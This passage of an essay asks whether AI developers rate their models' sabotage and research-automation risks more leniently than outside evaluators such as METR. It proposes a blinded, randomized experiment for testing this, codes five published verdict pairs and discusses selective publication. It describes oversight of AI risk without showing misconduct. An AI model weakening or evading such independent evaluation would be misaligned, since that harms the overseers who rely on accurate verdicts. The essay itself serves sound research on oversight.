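The payment reform is harder to copy because METR depends on developers for access, not money. The closest equivalent to a central pool would be access that a company could not withdraw from an evaluator that criticized it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

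### Drug trials and their sponsors

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who funded them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

The usual signs of a poor study did not explain this. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments, and they were better at concealing who received which. Anyone who relies on ratings of AI companies' evaluation practices should be worried by this, because a company could follow every recommended practice and still produce results that favored it.

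Conclusions also agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies, though only six papers measured this. A test for AI should therefore record a developer's results separately from the developer's conclusions.

In the Cochrane review, unlike the other two studies, sponsorship was not randomly assigned. Manufacturers may pay for more trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the gap without bias. A developer that rates its model's autonomy lower than outsiders do may also have good reasons that outsiders can't see.

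### A test for AI verdicts

A test of AI developers could assign roles at random, as in the forensic experiment, and repeat measurements, as in Gujarat. It would start with perhaps a dozen evidence files, each describing one model through test scores, staff surveys, usage data and examples of failure. Every reader of a file would see the same material, including the private evidence the developer had when it made its decision. Companies would be reluctant to share this evidence for current models. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could help competitors, but that reason should carry less weight once a model is a year or two old.

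All readers would need to apply the same threshold, and the organizers would need to settle its meaning in advance. Anthropic's July threshold, for example, can be interpreted in different ways. Given METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, one interpretation requires progress to be 2 times as fast as before and another about 2.7 times. If company staff used one and evaluators the other, they could reach different conclusions even if they read the evidence the same way.

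The files would hide the names of the companies and models. Some readers would probably still recognize a famous model from its scores, so the organizers should ask every reader at the end to guess the company. They could then check whether the results changed when they left out readers who guessed correctly.

The organizers would randomly split the readers into three equal groups. One would prepare a verdict for the developer, one would review the model for an outside evaluator, and one would have no role. Murrie and colleagues compared two opposing sides, so their result shows a gap but not which side's judgments shifted. A group without a role would help show that. Robson and colleagues also recommend a comparison group.

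The readers should come from AI companies, outside evaluators and universities, with each group spread evenly across the roles. A difference in readings between roles would show that the job itself changes how people read evidence, while a difference between company staff and evaluators in the same role would suggest that the organizations attract or train different kinds of reader.

A test with about 22 readers in each role would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest one in the forensic experiment, at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect half as large, it would need nearly 90 readers per role, and that many may be difficult to recruit from such a small field.

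Each reader would state the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, rather than answer yes or no, because readers who give the same answer can have very different probabilities in mind. They would separately state how high that probability would have to be before they would act. This would distinguish readers who interpret the evidence differently from those who only want different amounts of proof.

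Readers should also be able to call a file inconclusive, and the organizers should record those answers separately, as Robson and colleagues advise for forensic experiments. Researchers who code real verdicts should likewise record precautionary ones separately, because counting one of OpenAI's precautionary High ratings as a finding of High capability would overstate how much capability OpenAI thought it had seen.

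Before anyone read a file, the organizers would publish a plan that fixed the choice of models, the wording of the threshold, the main comparison and the rules for leaving out data. This step, called preregistration, prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the answer they expected.

Finally, someone would have to find out who was right. Independent testers could re-examine a random fifth of the models with longer tasks, bigger budgets and any better tests developed since, and could also use the company's records of how its research had gone. The forecasts could then be scored with the Brier score, a standard measure that takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0. Lower scores are better.

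Suppose the files cover ten models, and for each one the developer role gives a 10% probability that it has crossed the threshold, while the evaluator role gives 40%. If four of the models turn out to have crossed, the average squared error is 0.33 for the developer role and 0.24 for the evaluator role, so the evaluators were closer to the truth. If only one has crossed, the errors are 0.09 and 0.18, and the developers were closer. The gap between the two groups' estimates is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the developers were too lenient or the evaluators too easily alarmed.

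The experiment's main weakness would be that volunteers would hold their roles only temporarily. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes team loyalty and tunnel vision as possible causes of bias in hired experts. Company employees have years to develop both, and may also own shares. A volunteer reading a file has none of these influences, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that company employees are unbiased. Finding an effect would be more informative, though committees often review real verdicts and might correct or strengthen an individual's bias.

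Researchers could partly overcome this by collecting probabilities from real decisions. Whenever a developer reached a verdict, the developer and an outside evaluator could each give a third party a sealed record of their probability estimate and the cut-off they were using. The third party would open both records a year later. Competitors would learn nothing useful at the time, and neither side could adjust its number after seeing the other's.

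### Coding the present record

Nobody has run such a test, so the only evidence for now is the judgments that developers and outside evaluators have published. Five pairs of these judgments come close enough to a fair test to include, and METR is the outside evaluator in all of them. The table codes the verdict separately from the published argument because METR has often accepted the verdict but criticized the argument.

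| Models and question | Who judged risk or capability lower? | Did METR find the published argument too reassuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage (2025) | Neither | No, only overconfident in places |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage (March 2026) | Neither | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research (May 2026) | Neither | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Critical threshold (June 2026) | Neither | Not judged |
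| Anthropic's July 2026 models, early warning threshold (November 2026) | Anthropic | Yes |

Some of these codes are debatable. In the March sabotage review, for example, METR (2026) called several of Anthropic's supporting claims "weak without more analysis and experimentation" but still agreed with the overall verdict. The table leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because OpenAI and METR judged them against different thresholds. It also leaves out Jurkovic and colleagues' review, which covered the misalignment section of the same August report, and Cotra's opinion on Anthropic's threshold, which relied on METR's findings.

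The sign test is a simple way to judge whether the differences lean too far in one direction to be chance. It ignores ties and treats each remaining case as a coin toss, assuming that an unbiased developer would be the more lenient side half the time. The chance that six tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, where the factor of two covers both directions. Eight out of ten is weaker evidence than six out of six, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance 11% of the time. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below 0.05, which takes at least six cases even if all of them point the same way.

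The present record falls far short of this. The verdicts differ only once, and a single difference has to go one way or the other, so the test gives a p-value of 1. Even that difference depends on which version of Anthropic's report we use. In the private version, Anthropic also thought it plausible that its speedup exceeded a factor of two, so a coder using that version might record a tie.

METR found three published arguments too reassuring and found no argument too alarming, so a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.25. But the test doesn't really suit these findings, because a reviewer who checks an argument for low risk will rarely find it too alarming, even if the developer is honest.

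The choice of cases can change the result. A critic could count the overconfident passages in the 2025 sabotage report as leniency, and add Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.5 and Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism of the evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer would then be more lenient in six out of six cases, with a p-value of 0.03. Merging the two reviews of Opus 4.6 into one case would leave five out of five and raise the p-value to 0.06.

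A defender of the companies could reply with two differences in the other direction. CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 model below the developer's own claims, and Anthropic's estimate of its acceleration was higher than Greenblatt's forecast. Six of the eight differences would then point toward developer leniency, with a p-value of 0.29. These two cases do not involve a danger threshold, but the critic's additions also stretch the definition of a matched case. Someone who chose cases after seeing the outcomes could produce almost any result, so a fair test should set its rules for choosing them beforehand.

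### Repeated pairings

The sign test also assumes that the cases are independent, and most of these are not. Four of the five pair Anthropic with METR. Two of those four involve the same model and the same survey of sixteen employees, and METR used private material from one review in the next. If Anthropic tends to write thin arguments, or METR tends to ask for more evidence than other reviewers, the same difference will appear across those four cases.

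Suppose six cases form three pairs, and the two cases in each pair always come out alike. The chance that all six go in the same direction is then the chance that three coin tosses agree, which is 0.25, compared with 0.03 for six independent cases. In the extreme case, where one habit determines every result, a hundred reviews would contain no more information about direction than one. If METR did more reviews of Anthropic, we would learn more about those two organizations, but very little about whether developers in general are lenient.

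A persuasive count would need to include several developers and several evaluators. If developers were more lenient in three-quarters of all differences, a sign test would need about 30 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern. The five pairs in the table took about a year to appear. At that rate, 30 would take about six years even if every pair were independent and none were tied, and the thresholds would probably change several times in that period. The experiment with evidence files could give an answer much sooner.

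### Missing cases

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. This can distort the balance of published findings even if every finding is honest. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews of a developer with no overall bias, and find it too lenient in ten and too strict in the other ten. If the developer blocks half of the reviews that find it too lenient, the public sees five findings of leniency and ten of strictness, so the developer looks too strict. If evaluators instead publish every finding of leniency but only half of the findings of strictness, the public sees ten of leniency and five of strictness, and the same developer looks too lenient.

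A company's choice of which models outsiders may examine could have an even larger effect. If it invites evaluators only when a model is far below a threshold, the two sides will nearly always agree, and the record will omit the borderline models, where leniency would matter most. There is no evidence that any company has done this deliberately. But OpenAI reported no outside test of GPT-6 Astra's ability to automate research, although its successor reached High eleven weeks later.

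A body with some independence from a company's managers could reduce the problem by ordering reviews itself. Anthropic has one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed parts of that report, but under agreements with Anthropic.

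Publication should not depend on the company's approval either. METR says its agreements for the Frontier Risk Report gave the four companies no right to approve publication, unlike some of its earlier arrangements. Those terms are a better model for a fair test, but the report pooled its findings across the companies, so it does not add to the number of matched cases.

A public register would help with both problems. For each new frontier model, it could record whether an outside evaluator asked to assess the model's autonomy, whether the developer agreed, which threshold the evaluator was to apply, and whether a verdict was published. Researchers could then count refusals and unpublished reviews as missing cases and calculate how much the result would change if all of them had gone against the developer.
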